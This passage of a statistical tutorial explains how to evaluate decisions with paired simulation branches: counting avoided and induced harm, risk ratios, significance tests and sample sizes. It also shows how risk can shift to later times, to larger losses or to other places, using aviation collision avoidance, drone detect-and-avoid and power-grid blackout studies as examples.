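After running many pairs of branches, the analyst can sort the pairs by whether harm occurred in each branch. Each letter in this table stands for the number of pairs in its cell.

| | Harm in the decision branch | No harm in the decision branch |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the baseline branch | Unresolved (*u*) | Avoided (*a*) |
| No harm in the baseline branch | Induced (*i*) | Absent from both (*s*) |

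The decision branches contain *u* + *i* cases of harm and the baseline branches contain *u* + *a*, so the decision changes the total by *i* − *a*. A controller that prevents ten overloads and causes nine has the same net effect as one that prevents one and causes none. Only the full table distinguishes the two controllers, though how the cases are split within it also depends on how the simulator links the two branches' random draws.

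### The risk ratio and its two parts

Aviation engineers usually divide the two totals instead of subtracting them. The result is the risk ratio, which separates into an unresolved part and an induced part:

risk ratio = (*u* + *i*) ÷ (*u* + *a*) = *u* ÷ (*u* + *a*) + *i* ÷ (*u* + *a*).

A risk ratio of 0 percent means no harm remains, and 100 percent means the total harm is unchanged. For airliners, the harm is usually a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In their review, Katz and colleagues put the chance that such an event is an actual collision below one in ten.

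ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, has long recognized that collision avoidance equipment can't prevent every collision and may cause some. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) gives ICAO's targets for systems equivalent to TCAS as risk ratios of 18 percent when the other aircraft has no such system and 4 percent when it has one. A system could meet either target even if it had caused every collision that still occurred.

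The two parts need different remedies. Earlier detection or a stronger manoeuvre might prevent an unresolved collision, but an induced collision involves aircraft that would have passed safely if the system had done nothing. In *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023) simulated pilots who look out for each other's aircraft. The researchers expect some induced cases in any such simulation, but warn that a large number could mean the avoidance logic creates a hazard under specific conditions.

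Raynaud and Arino (2006), in *Final report on the safety of ACAS II in the European RVSM*, found a hazard of this kind in high-altitude European airspace, where airliners cruise 1,000 feet apart. They estimated about 170 collisions per 10 billion flight hours without TCAS and about 3 with it. About a third of the remaining risk was induced, arising when one pilot manoeuvred against the system's advice.

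*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, that killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft. TCAS told a Russian airliner to climb and a DHL cargo plane to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS, but the Russian crew obeyed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend. TCAS could have reversed its advice to both crews but did not, because its projections assumed that the Russian aircraft was climbing.

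European researchers proposed that TCAS should check how its own aircraft is actually moving, and Raynaud and Arino recommended adopting the change. Kuchar and Drumm caution that in many encounters, reversing a climb or descend instruction would bring the aircraft closer together. An evaluation of the new logic therefore has to count the collisions it causes as well as those it prevents.

### A delivery drone that dodges

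In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026), Callari, Kamon and colleagues at Amazon's drone delivery business compared two ways for the company's MK30 drone to dodge other aircraft ("DAA" means detect and avoid). They simulated 10,000 encounters with helicopters, aeroplanes, ultralights and hot-air balloons, and ran each one with and without a manoeuvre. The drone's planned route and the other aircraft's flight path were the same in both versions, and the other aircraft never reacted. To dodge, the drone moved up to 30 metres sideways, up or down, and began returning to its route after 20 seconds.

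Under the direct policy (ACPA), the drone steers away from where it expects the other aircraft to be when the two are closest. The perpendicular policy (APD) allows for errors in that estimate. The drone's cameras measure direction well but distance poorly, so the other aircraft's possible positions lie close to a plane containing both aircraft's directions of travel. Under this policy, the drone steers at right angles to that plane.

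| | Direct policy | Perpendicular policy |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 947 | 955 |
| Collisions induced | 48 | 9 |
| Collisions unresolved | 33 | 25 |
| No collision in either branch | 8,972 | 9,011 |
| Risk ratio | 8.27% | 3.47% |
| Unresolved part | 3.37% | 2.55% |
| Induced part | 4.90% | 0.92% |

The direct policy left 47 more collisions than the other policy, and it had induced 39 of them. Counting only rescues would miss those 39 and make the policies look nearly equal, at 947 and 955. The direct policy probably induced collisions because the drone sometimes misjudges which side the other aircraft will pass on. If the drone expects an aircraft to pass ten metres to its left but the aircraft passes ten metres to its right, dodging right takes the drone into the aircraft's path.

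Callari and colleagues also checked that the baseline was the same for both policies. Avoided and unresolved collisions add up to 980 in each column, and the baseline totals also match for each type of aircraft. A mismatch would have meant that something besides the manoeuvre differed between the two sets of runs. Comparing the baseline outcomes encounter by encounter would be a stricter check, because the totals would still match if two encounters had swapped results.

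The ranking depends on how much room the drone has. When Callari and colleagues halved the vertical room to 15 metres and reran the same encounters, the risk ratio was 8.8 percent for the direct policy and 12.7 percent for the perpendicular one. The perpendicular policy usually sends the drone up or down, so it lost half its movement in most encounters.

The risk ratio also depends on how dangerous the encounters were to begin with. Raynaud and Arino point out that it can change when the underlying risk changes, even if the avoidance system stays the same, so they recommend reporting both. To see why, write *p*₀ for the share of encounters that end in a collision under the baseline. Then

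risk ratio = share of baseline collisions left unresolved + share of safe encounters made harmful × (1 − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₀.

In the drone study, *p*₀ is 9.8 percent, and the direct policy caused collisions in 0.53 percent of the encounters that were safe without it. If the policy prevented and caused collisions at the same rates but *p*₀ were 1 percent, the risk ratio would be 56 percent. At 0.5 percent, it would be about 109 percent, and the policy would cause more collisions than it prevented. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because a set with fewer collisions would contain more aircraft too distant to trigger a manoeuvre. It still shows why an evaluation needs a realistic number of harmless encounters.

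### Could the difference be chance?

The direct policy led to 81 collisions and the perpendicular policy to 34 on the same encounters. Both policies led to a collision in 25 encounters and neither did in 9,910, so these encounters can't show which policy is safer. McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, the encounters in which the outcomes differ. Only the direct policy led to a collision in 56 of them, and only the perpendicular policy did in the other 9.

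If the policies were equally safe, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin. The test calculates how often coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the pairs did. For fixed-wing aircraft, the split was 11 to 1. Twelve tosses can come out in 4,096 ways, of which 26 have at most one head or at most one tail, so the *p*-value is 26 ÷ 4,096, or 0.006. For all encounters together, the *p*-value is about two in a billion.

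A confidence interval shows how large the difference might be. With *b* and *c* for the two discordant counts and *N* for the number of encounters,

difference = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *N*,

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *N*) ÷ *N*.

The direct policy therefore causes 47 more collisions per 10,000 encounters, with a 95 percent interval of about 31 to 63. If each policy had faced its own random set of encounters, the study would have needed about 76 percent more encounters for the same precision. Neither this interval nor the tiny *p*-value accounts for a change in the drone's room to manoeuvre, and such a change reversed the result.

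The standard error formula works poorly when there are few discordant pairs. For small counts, Callari and colleagues report an upper limit calculated by treating collisions as rare, independent events. Only 1 of the 566 baseline collisions with balloons remained under either policy, a risk ratio of 0.18 percent, but the upper 95 percent limit is 0.84 percent. If an evaluation finds no induced harm in *n* independent pairs, the upper 95 percent limit on the rate of such harm is about 3 ÷ *n*, or 3 per thousand for 1,000 pairs.

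### How many seeds and how many starting situations

Results vary for two reasons. Some starting situations suit the decision better than others, and within one situation the outcome varies from seed to seed. For *K* situations with *m* seeds each, the variance of the average paired difference is

σ²(situations) ÷ *K* + σ²(seeds) ÷ (*K* × *m*).

More seeds reduce only the second term. Suppose the controller's average effect on the street varies between situations with a standard deviation of 30 kilowatt-hours, and the paired difference varies within a situation with a standard deviation of 60 kilowatt-hours. Each row below uses 1,000 pairs of runs.

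| Starting situations | Seeds for each | Standard error in kilowatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.7 |

An analyst who treated the 1,000 pairs in the last row as independent would calculate a standard error of about 2.1, less than a quarter of the true figure. Averaging over the seeds within each situation, then calculating the standard error from the ten averages, corrects this.

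If preparing new situations takes no extra effort, the most precise design uses one seed for each. If preparing a new situation takes as much effort as *c* pairs of runs, the best number of seeds per situation is √(*c* × σ²(seeds) ÷ σ²(situations)). On the street, with *c* = 9, the best number is six.

Finding out where a decision goes wrong also requires several seeds per situation. Callari and colleagues ran each encounter with only one set of detector errors, so some of the 48 induced collisions may have resulted from unlucky detections, while others may come from positions where the direct policy usually fails. Replaying those 48 encounters with new detector errors would separate the two.

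For yes-or-no outcomes, a pilot study gives a rough idea of the sample size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 percent level, an analyst needs about

7.85 × share of discordant pairs ÷ difference²

pairs. For the two drone policies, that is 7.85 × 0.0065 ÷ 0.0047², or about 2,300 encounters. A sample of that size would probably show which policy is safer, but it would contain only about two collisions induced by the perpendicular policy, too few to learn what causes them.

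Measuring rare harms takes far larger samples. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) used 500,000 sampled encounters to test version 7.1 of TCAS. Katz and colleagues note in their review that estimating a probability of one in a billion directly would take billions of simulations. Importance sampling reduces the number needed by generating dangerous encounters more often than they occur in reality and giving each one less weight. If an analyst makes close passes ten times as common, each should count as one tenth of a case. Underhill and colleagues weight their unresolved and induced cases in this way, because raw counts would reflect how often those cases occur in the artificial sample rather than in reality.

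### Outcomes measured on a scale

Many harms vary in size, and the average paired difference can hide which cases get worse. Suppose one controller reduces overload by 10 kilowatt-hours every night. Another reduces it by 30 on nine nights in ten and increases it by 170 on the tenth. Both reduce overload by an average of 10 kilowatt-hours a night. A plot of each controller's paired differences, sorted from best to worst, would show the nights that got worse. Without a plot, the analyst can report the share of nights that got worse and several percentiles, along with the mean.

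The uneven controller is also harder to evaluate. A random sample of 20 nights has a 12 percent chance of missing all the bad ones, in which case every sampled night would show a reduction of 30. With 100 nights in the expected proportions, the 95 percent interval for the mean runs from about −22 to +2.

Yes-or-no counts are useful when a threshold matters, but they don't distinguish a miss by one metre from a miss by a hundred. In a study of encounters with several aircraft, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) counted near mid-air collisions as resolved, unresolved or induced, and also recorded how an additional aircraft changed the vertical distance between the first two.

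### Errors that produce false success

An analyst who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will find too many successes. Suppose a decision has no effect, and the analyst tests the data after each of five equal batches, stopping at the first *p*-value below 0.05. The chance of a false positive is about 14 percent instead of 5. To avoid this, the analyst can fix the number of pairs in advance or use a sequential test, which sets stricter thresholds for the early tests.

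Choosing episodes because they began badly causes a different error. Suppose every night has a 10 percent chance of overload, independent of other nights. If an analyst reruns only the recorded nights that had an overload, using new random events, about 90 percent will have no overload even if the controller does nothing. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. It can explain recoveries like those in Canale and Soulis's 16 failed runs, where the agent later succeeded without any correction.

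Running both branches under the same random events removes that false gain, but selecting cases by their baseline outcome still hides the harm a policy causes. If Callari and colleagues had examined only the 980 encounters that ended in a collision without a manoeuvre, they could not have found any collisions caused by either policy, and the direct policy's risk ratio would have been 3.4 percent instead of 8.3 percent. An analyst should therefore select cases using only what was known at the decision point.

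Testing many measures also makes a false positive likely. With 20 independent measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one gives a *p*-value below 0.05 is 64 percent. The simplest protection is to name one main measure beforehand. Another is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Callari and colleagues tested three types of aircraft separately, so their threshold was 0.05 ÷ 3, or 0.017. All three results in favour of the perpendicular policy had *p*-values below it.

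Pooling different kinds of cases can hide a group that does badly. Balloons accounted for 566 of the 980 baseline collisions in the drone study, and both policies avoided all but one of these.

| Other aircraft | Baseline collisions | Direct policy: unresolved + induced | Perpendicular policy: unresolved + induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons | 566 | 1 + 0 (0.2%) | 1 + 0 (0.2%) |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 118 | 13 + 9 (18.6%) | 11 + 1 (10.2%) |
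| Helicopters | 234 | 16 + 22 (16.2%) | 11 + 5 (6.8%) |
| Ultralights | 62 | 3 + 17 (32.3%) | 2 + 3 (8.1%) |

Excluding the balloons raises the direct policy's risk ratio from 8.3 to 19.3 percent and the perpendicular policy's from 3.5 to 8.0 percent. The simulated mix of aircraft doesn't match the mix in real airspace, so Callari and colleagues recommend using the separate ratios for other places.

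Two systems can also have similar totals but fail in different situations. In the 2022 study by Katz and colleagues, a hovering aircraft had a risk ratio of 20.9 percent when it avoided others by changing speed and 17.2 percent when it avoided them by turning. Changing speed failed mostly in head-on and overtaking encounters, while turning worked about equally well whichever direction the other aircraft came from.

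A decision can increase harm even when a test finds no significant difference. Suppose a controller avoids two overloads and induces six in 500 nights. McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 0.29, but the 95 percent interval for the net change runs from about 0.3 fewer to 1.9 more overloads per 100 nights. To claim that a decision is no worse overall, the analyst should state in advance the largest acceptable increase in harm and check that the whole interval lies below it. The analyst should still count the induced cases separately.

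## Testing whether risk moved to later periods or to rarer, larger losses

A count of cases helped and harmed can miss harm that returns after the horizon ends, and it gives a brief overload the same weight as a burnt-out transformer. To test whether a decision moved risk to later periods or to rarer, larger losses, the analyst has to track how the branches differ over time and compare how often each one produces losses of each size.

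### Adding up the difference over time

Write *D*(*t*) for the paired difference in harm during time step *t*. The cumulative paired difference is

*C*(*T*) = *D*(1) + *D*(2) + … + *D*(*T*).

*C*(*T*) is the effect the analyst would report if the horizon ended at *T*, so a plot of *C* shows the result for every horizon. The table gives the values of *C* for the four night-time charging plans, in kilowatt-hours of overload compared with charging on arrival.

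| Charging plan | By 7 p.m. | By 8 p.m. | By 2 a.m. | By 6 a.m. | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 cars at 2 a.m., 13 at 3 a.m. | −50 | −100 | −100 | −100 | The gain stays |
| 31 cars at 2 a.m., 9 at 3 a.m. | −50 | −100 | −100 | −60 | Part of the gain is lost |
| 37 cars at 2 a.m., 3 at 3 a.m. | −50 | −100 | −100 | 0 | The gain returns to zero |
| All 40 cars at 2 a.m. | −50 | −100 | −100 | +30 | The gain becomes a loss |

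The curve falls while the decision is preventing harm, rises while it is causing harm, and stays flat while both branches have the same harm. The effect can still change after a flat stretch, since all four curves are flat for six hours before three of them rise.

*Human-in-the-Loop Simulation for Real-Time Exploration of HVAC Demand Flexibility* (2025) gives an example in which most of the displacement is harmless. In a simulated building, the thermostat setting was 1 °C higher than normal from noon to 2 p.m. The air conditioning used much less power during those two hours and briefly more afterwards. Over 24 hours, the building used 327.55 kilowatt-hours instead of 331.19, a saving of about 1 percent.

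*Conditional Tensor Diffusion* (2026) plots the same kind of curve for real households that faced changing electricity prices. Because those days couldn't be rerun, a statistical model estimated what the households would have used without the price signals. For all but two of the signals, the response looked better during the targeted hours than over the whole day. An estimated baseline needs extra care because a small error in the same direction every hour also accumulates. An error of 0.02 kilowatt-hours an hour grows to almost half a kilowatt-hour in a day.

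*D* can return to zero without *C* doing so. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) estimates how much of the energy saving expected from greater efficiency disappears as the economy adjusts. For February 2020, the estimate is 77 percent after one year, 92.5 percent after two and 99.5 percent after five. After five years, energy use is almost back to where it would have been, so *D* is close to zero. But later energy use doesn't cancel the savings from the first few years, so *C* levels off below zero. *C* would return to zero only if energy use later rose above the baseline.

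### How long to run the branches

The simulation has to cover a long enough period for postponed harm to appear. Charging cars takes hours, but heat damage to a transformer builds up over years, and a power company may take decades to rebuild its network. The slowest process the decision could affect is a better guide for choosing the period than the length of the event that prompted the decision.

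An analyst who extends the horizon until the verdict stops changing could watch the curve and stop at its lowest point. To avoid this, the analyst can fix the stopping rule in advance instead of the horizon, for example "until all postponed work has finished in both branches, and then for as long again." On the street, the last car finishes at 4 a.m., ten hours after the decision, so this rule extends the run to 2 p.m. the next day. Publishing the whole curve lets readers check whether another stopping point would have given a different answer.

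A longer horizon also adds noise. If the hourly differences vary independently, the standard deviation of *C* grows with the square root of the number of hours, so a horizon ten times as long makes it about three times as large. A real early gain can then be impossible to distinguish from zero. The analyst should report this result as inconclusive, not as evidence that the gain vanished.

An evaluation can miss displaced risk by checking the wrong hours, just as it can by stopping too soon. *Time Window-Based Netload Range Cost Curves for Coordinated Transmission and Distribution Planning* (2026) models batteries that support the grid and must recharge later, which causes a rebound in load. One rule allows no rebound during a protected set of hours, even when the batteries can reduce the load by about 2,900 kilowatts, because they recharge at other times. Under another rule, the rebound rises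 with the amount of support and exceeds 1,400 kilowatts. An evaluator who checked only the protected hours would find no rebound under the first rule, however much recharging raised the load at other times.

### What each branch leaves behind

Every run has to end, and the two branches may end in different conditions.

| Left at the end | Example | Harm after the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | Cars that still need charging | An overload when they charge |
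| Depleted reserve | An empty neighbourhood battery | No protection at the next peak |
| Postponed work | A skipped transformer inspection | A fault that nobody found |
| Wear | Insulation aged by heat | An earlier breakdown |

If the backlog will clear soon, the simplest solution is to keep running until it does. Otherwise, the analyst can add a terminal value, an estimate of the future harm that each final state will lead to:

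effect = *C*(*T*) + *V*(final state of the decision branch) − *V*(final state of the baseline branch).

Here *V* is the average harm after *T*. To estimate it, the analyst restarts the simulation many times from each final state, using the same policy from both. Suppose the street evaluation ends at midnight and the controller has booked 31 cars for 2 a.m. and 9 for 3 a.m. Those bookings will cause 40 kilowatt-hours of overload. The baseline branch has no cars waiting and adds no later overload, so the effect is −100 + 40 − 0 = −60, the same as in the full run.

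Applying a fixed penalty to each unit of backlog is quicker but can be badly wrong. At 2 a.m. the transformer has room for 27 cars without any overload, but each additional car adds 10 kilowatt-hours of overload. The penalty therefore has to depend on the total backlog.

A terminal value can also cover events that might not happen. Suppose a neighbourhood battery prevents 100 kilowatt-hours of overload in the evening but can't recharge until the following afternoon. One morning in five is cold enough to cause another 100 kilowatt-hours of overload, which a full battery would prevent. Leaving the battery empty overnight therefore adds an expected 20 kilowatt-hours of overload, so using it in the evening changes the expected total by −80 kilowatt-hours rather than −100.

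### How discounting can hide delayed harm

Many agents learn from discounted rewards, which give harm slightly less weight with each step into the future. If the street's controller works in five-minute steps and multiplies the weight by 0.99 at every step, harm just under six hours away counts half as much as immediate harm.

| All 40 cars at 2 a.m. | Without discounting | With discounting from 6 p.m. |
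|---|---|---|
| Evening overload prevented | 100 | 89 |
| Night overload caused | 130 | 47 |
| Effect | +30 | −42 |

An agent trained this way would learn to prefer the 2 a.m. plan to charging on arrival. An evaluator who reuses the agent's training score will also call the plan an improvement.

Over longer periods, even a modest yearly discount rate can change the verdict. If a decision prevents 100 hours of power cuts now and causes 130 hours ten years later, a rate of 3 percent a year reduces the later harm to 97 hours. Discounting money makes sense because money can earn interest in the meantime, but it is less clear that a power cut or an injury matters less because it happens later. The analyst can report the undiscounted effect and the rate at which the verdict changes, here about 2.7 percent a year.

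### Appliances that wait for a better moment

European grids run at a frequency of about 50 hertz, or cycles per second. The frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. A refrigerator or water heater can measure the frequency at its socket and, if it is low, delay switching on until it recovers. Engineers call this dynamic demand control. It reduces demand when generation is short, but the appliance still has to do the postponed cooling or heating later.

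Tchawou Tchuisseu, Gomila and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of dynamic-demand-control appliances on the power grid frequency*, simulated 1,000 appliances, or groups of appliances, supplied by a single model power plant. They chose the rate at which appliances switch on and off so that the simulated frequency varied like the frequency they had measured at a wall socket. An appliance due to switch on is delayed if the frequency is below 49.95 hertz, and one due to switch off is delayed if it is above 50.05 hertz. A delayed appliance switches on once the frequency has risen far enough above 50 hertz, or off once the frequency has fallen far enough below. Each delayed switch happens at a random moment so that the appliances don't all switch together.

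The recovery threshold, the distance from 50 hertz at which appliances may catch up, determined where the risk went.

| Recovery threshold | Variance of the frequency | Postponed tasks | Large swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | High | None | Almost none above 0.2 hertz |
| 0.037 hertz | Lowest | Few | Rare, but some beyond the legal limits |
| 0.06 hertz | Low | Fairly few | Rarer than at 0.037 hertz, but still likelier than without control |
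| 0.1 hertz | Low | Growing without limit | Very rare |

Someone comparing only variance would choose the 0.037 setting, even though its rare extreme swings could trigger a blackout. The 0.1 hertz setting would look best on the frequency record alone, where the swings are small because the appliances hardly ever catch up. Their backlog was still growing when the simulation ended after 135 hours. A longer run wouldn't clear the backlog, so its growth is a reason to reject this setting.

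Randomizing the recovery doesn't fully prevent the large swings. The number of appliances that catch up in a given minute depends on how many are waiting, so when the backlog is large, many can start within a short time by chance. The sudden change in demand then moves the frequency.

In *Reduction of power grid fluctuations by communication between smart devices*, Tchawou Tchuisseu, Gomila and Colet (2018) let the appliances coordinate. If the frequency is too low for an appliance to switch on, the appliance checks whether another in its group has recently switched off. If so, it may switch on anyway, since the two changes cancel out. The researchers compared no control, basic control and coordinated control on the same random schedule of intended switching. Coordination cut the backlog almost tenfold, and the large peaks disappeared from the frequency record. Groups of 250 appliances were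 enough to avoid large swings in practice.

The variance was still higher with coordination, at 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ compared with 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ under basic control, because the frequency spent long periods slightly above or below 50 hertz. Such small deviations raise the variance but pose little danger. In both studies, the setting with the lower variance had the more dangerous extremes. When only some appliances could communicate, coordination also caused the others to accumulate more postponed tasks, because the frequency less often reached the level at which they could catch up.

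### A blackout model with quiet hours

A later study found a more favourable result in a different kind of model, OPA, which simulates blackouts that spread through a transmission network. (The name stands for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the research centre PSERC and the University of Alaska.) Power lines fail at random, the program reroutes the power, and any line that this overloads may fail too. If the remaining lines and generators can't meet demand, some customers lose power.

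In *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system blackouts*, Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues (2020) shortened OPA's time step from a day to five minutes. They added a daily demand cycle and random bursts of demand, such as many devices switching on at once. A controller postpones the bursts while total demand is high and releases them at random when demand is low. Without bursts, the network of 400 nodes and 617 lines has a blackout on about three days in ten.

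The results depend on *b*, which sets the size of the bursts. At *b* = 0.1, an average burst adds about 8 percent to demand at one node.

| | Smaller bursts (*b* below 0.1) | Larger bursts (*b* above 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Blackouts compared with the same bursts and no control | Fewer | Fewer |
| Blackouts compared with no bursts at all | About as many | More |
| Sizes of blackouts | More medium-sized ones, but no heavier tail | Similar with and without control |
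| Time of day | Mostly evening, as without control | Many at night and in the early morning |

With larger bursts, the controller therefore moves part of the harm outside the evening peak. It still reduces the total number of blackouts, but evaluating only the evening peak would exaggerate the benefit.

Differences between the models probably explain why control made extreme events more likely in the first study of appliances but not in the blackout model. Average demand in the appliance model is constant, so postponed tasks return to a grid that is as busy as before. In the blackout model, they can wait until night, when demand is lower. Carreras and colleagues give this reason for the improvement over earlier OPA studies, in which control led to longer tails. Those studies used one-day time steps, so tasks could not move to a quieter part of the day.

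The models also measure different harms. Swings in frequency develop within seconds, so a model that calculates power flows every five minutes can't show them. The favourable result for blackouts therefore doesn't contradict the earlier warning about frequency. A controller could move demand safely into the night and still cause a dangerous swing when many appliances start at once.

Simulations of electric cars depend on a similar choice. Of the 38 simulations Hirth reviewed, only four let the electricity price respond to the cars' demand, and all four found lower peaks than studies with fixed prices and a similar share of electric cars. Before comparing the sizes of two rebounds, an analyst should check what each model allows to change when the postponed demand returns.

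### From many small losses to a few large ones

An exceedance curve shows how often losses are larger than each possible size. To draw one, the analyst sorts the total losses from *M* runs from smallest to largest. The estimated probability of a loss larger than the one in position *i* is

*R* = 1 − (*i* − 1) ÷ (*M* − 1).

If the losses from 101 simulated nights are sorted from smallest to largest, for example, the 91st has an exceedance probability of 10 percent. The analyst plots exceedance probability against loss size, with one curve for each branch, usually on logarithmic scales so that rare events remain visible. If the decision's curve lies below the baseline's for small losses and above it for large ones, the decision has moved risk from small losses to large ones.

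How the simulator links the two branches' random draws affects a plot of paired differences, but not the average effect or the expected shape of each curve.

Expected shortfall summarizes the tail in one number, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent. Suppose a street has an overload of 100 kilowatt-hours on 10 percent of nights without a controller, and 1,000 kilowatt-hours on 0.5 percent of nights with one.

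| | Without the controller | With the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with an overload | 10% | 0.5% |
| Average overload per night | 10 | 5 |
| Average over the worst 10% of nights | 100 | 50 |
| Average over the worst 1% of nights | 100 | 500 |

The controller halves the average overload but makes the worst 1 percent of nights five times as bad. Results for the worst 10 percent don't show the problem because they include so many harmless nights. The analyst should choose the percentage in advance, based on the size of loss the system can't withstand, and also report the whole exceedance curve.

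These figures compare the worst nights in each branch, which may not be the same nights. Averaging the largest paired differences would instead measure how much the decision worsened the nights on which it did the most harm.

A mean over a few runs often misses rare, large losses. In this example, a sample of 100 nights with the controller has a 61 percent chance of containing no overload, in which case the estimated average and expected shortfall would both be zero. A sample with exactly one overload would give an average of 10, twice the true figure.

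The problem is worse when losses follow a power law, in which the probability of exceeding a size falls as a power of that size. In *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) report this pattern over much of the range of blackout sizes in North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. They point out that if costs rise with blackout size about as fast as probabilities fall, large blackouts can contribute as much to total risk as small ones, or more.

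Suppose that doubling the size of a blackout halves the probability of exceeding it, and that sizes range from 1 to 10,000. Only one blackout in a thousand is larger than 1,000, but these account for about a third of the average loss. A simulation of 100 blackouts has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them. This rate of decay in probability is at the steep end of the range that Dobson and colleagues give for North America. With slower decay, large blackouts would account for even more of the average loss.

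Some studies describe the tail by its exponent, which measures how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. *Predicting Power Grid Failures Using Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) uses the exponent of outage sizes in Texas from 2014 to 2022 to look for warning signs before the crisis of February 2021. A smaller exponent means that large outages are more common relative to small ones, but the exponent can also fall because small outages became rarer. If a controller prevents 90 of 100 small outages and none of 10 large ones, large outages rise from 9 to 50 percent of the total, even though their number is unchanged. An analyst judging a decision should therefore count large events per night or per year rather than as a share of all events.

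### When preventing small blackouts leads to larger ones

The clearest simulated example of risk moving from small events to large ones also comes from OPA. Besides its fast process, the original model has a slow one in which demand grows by about 2 percent a year and engineers increase the capacity of the lines involved in each blackout. Dobson and colleagues ran this version on a standard test network with 118 buses (connection points). They then stopped overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded, to represent operators who had got better at handling small problems.

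Small events became rarer, as intended. Once the grid had adjusted to the change, however, large events were more frequent than before. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2004), in *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts*, had already described this effect and compared several thresholds for the number of overloaded lines. The mechanism works as follows:

1. Operators prevent small blackouts by keeping overloaded lines in service.
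2. Engineers in the model add line capacity only after blackouts, so fewer blackouts lead to fewer upgrades.
3. Demand keeps growing, and the lines lose their spare capacity.
4. Eventually, a disturbance overloads ten or more lines at once, which is too many for the operators' new method.
5. As lines fail, their power moves to other lines that have little room for it, and the failures spread widely.
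6. The large blackouts lead to upgrades, until upgrades and growth are in balance again.

The growth rate shows roughly how quickly this can happen. In one OPA run, the average line settled at about 70 percent of capacity. If the power on such a line grows by 2 percent a year and nobody upgrades the line, its loading reaches 85 percent after ten years. The 7 percent capacity increase used in the 2020 version of the model offsets only about three and a half years of that growth.

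The same feedback appeared when Carreras and colleagues increased the bursts without adding a controller. Blackouts became more frequent, but average line loading fell because each blackout led to more upgrades. An evaluator should compare line loading at the end of the two branches, because a branch with fewer blackouts may have used up spare capacity that the other still has.

Newman, Carreras and colleagues, in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, found that better prevention made large blackouts more frequent only in some cases, and that it can also make blackouts of all sizes rarer while leaving the ratio of large to small ones unchanged. The measure of size matters too. Dobson and colleagues' comparison counts overloaded or failed lines, and a line can fail without any customer losing power.

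The result depends on the assumption that upgrades follow blackouts. Real engineers also respond to near misses and to simulated failures, although Dobson and colleagues think these responses are weaker. If engineers upgraded a line every time operators had to rescue it, preventing the blackout would no longer prevent the upgrade, and the increase in large blackouts would probably shrink or disappear. The result also depends on steady demand growth, because without it the lines wouldn't gradually fill up.

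Dobson and colleagues also say it is an open question how close real grids are to the balance the model reaches between growth and upgrades. The power law in real blackout data fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. They describe a rival theory, highly optimized tolerance, in which a power law arises because engineers distribute limited protection as efficiently as they can.

An analyst can test the mechanism inside the model by running it with and without preventing small blackouts, both on a fixed grid and on one that grows and receives upgrades. If prevention increases large blackouts only on the changing grid, the slow feedback is responsible. The runs on the changing grid have to cover decades, because the early years would show only the fall in small blackouts.

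Recent blackout research has mostly examined other parts of the problem. *Nodal Braess's Paradox and Inertia Destabilization with Dynamic Node and Line Failures* (2026) criticizes the usual practice, which OPA follows, of treating a spreading blackout as a series of steady states. Real failures also depend on rapid changes between those states, and the paper cites earlier work that found a network significantly more vulnerable when these changes were included. OPA may therefore underestimate how far failures spread in both the baseline and the decision branch. It is unclear how this would change the difference between them.

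*Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) examines how the move to renewable energy changes the risk of large blackouts in Europe. Wind and solar plants are often concentrated in certain regions, and electricity markets send more power over long distances, so lines carry heavier loads. These heavier loads are a present-day reason to expect the growing strain that OPA assumes, but they aren't evidence that engineers add capacity mainly after blackouts, which the OPA result also requires.

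## Testing whether risk moved to other parts of the system

A decision can also move harm to another place or another group of people at the same moment. To detect this, the analyst has to count harm in every part of the system that the decision can reach and compare the parts one by one. Using a longer time horizon or looking more closely at the one transformer the controller protects won't reveal it.

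### Drawing the system boundary

Suppose the street's controller sends ten of the forty drivers to public chargers on nearby streets, five in each hour, instead of postponing charging. The remaining cars draw 150 kilowatts on top of the homes' 250, so the street's transformer stays exactly at its limit. But the ten cars still need 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which other transformers have to supply.

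To draw the boundary, the analyst follows whatever the action pushes out of the measured part to every place where it can arrive.

| What the action pushes out | Where it can arrive |
|---|---|
| Electrical load | Neighbouring transformers |
| Road traffic | Side streets and the next junction |
| Patients | Other hospitals, family doctors or their own homes |
| Cost | Suppliers, customers or workers |
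| Attention | Alarms that staff now have less time to check |

Cost and attention are harder to track than cars because the amount that arrives may differ from the amount that left. *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (Shu and Wei, 2026) gives examples from online platforms. A rule for sellers can reduce buyers' risk but raise sellers' compliance costs. A moderation rule can reduce visible abuse but give moderators more appeals to handle, and a count of abusive posts would miss those appeals.

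When the total stays the same, it can be used to check whether any cars are unaccounted for. If thirty of forty cars charge on the street and only eight charge elsewhere inside the boundary, the other two have either left the boundary or gone without electricity.

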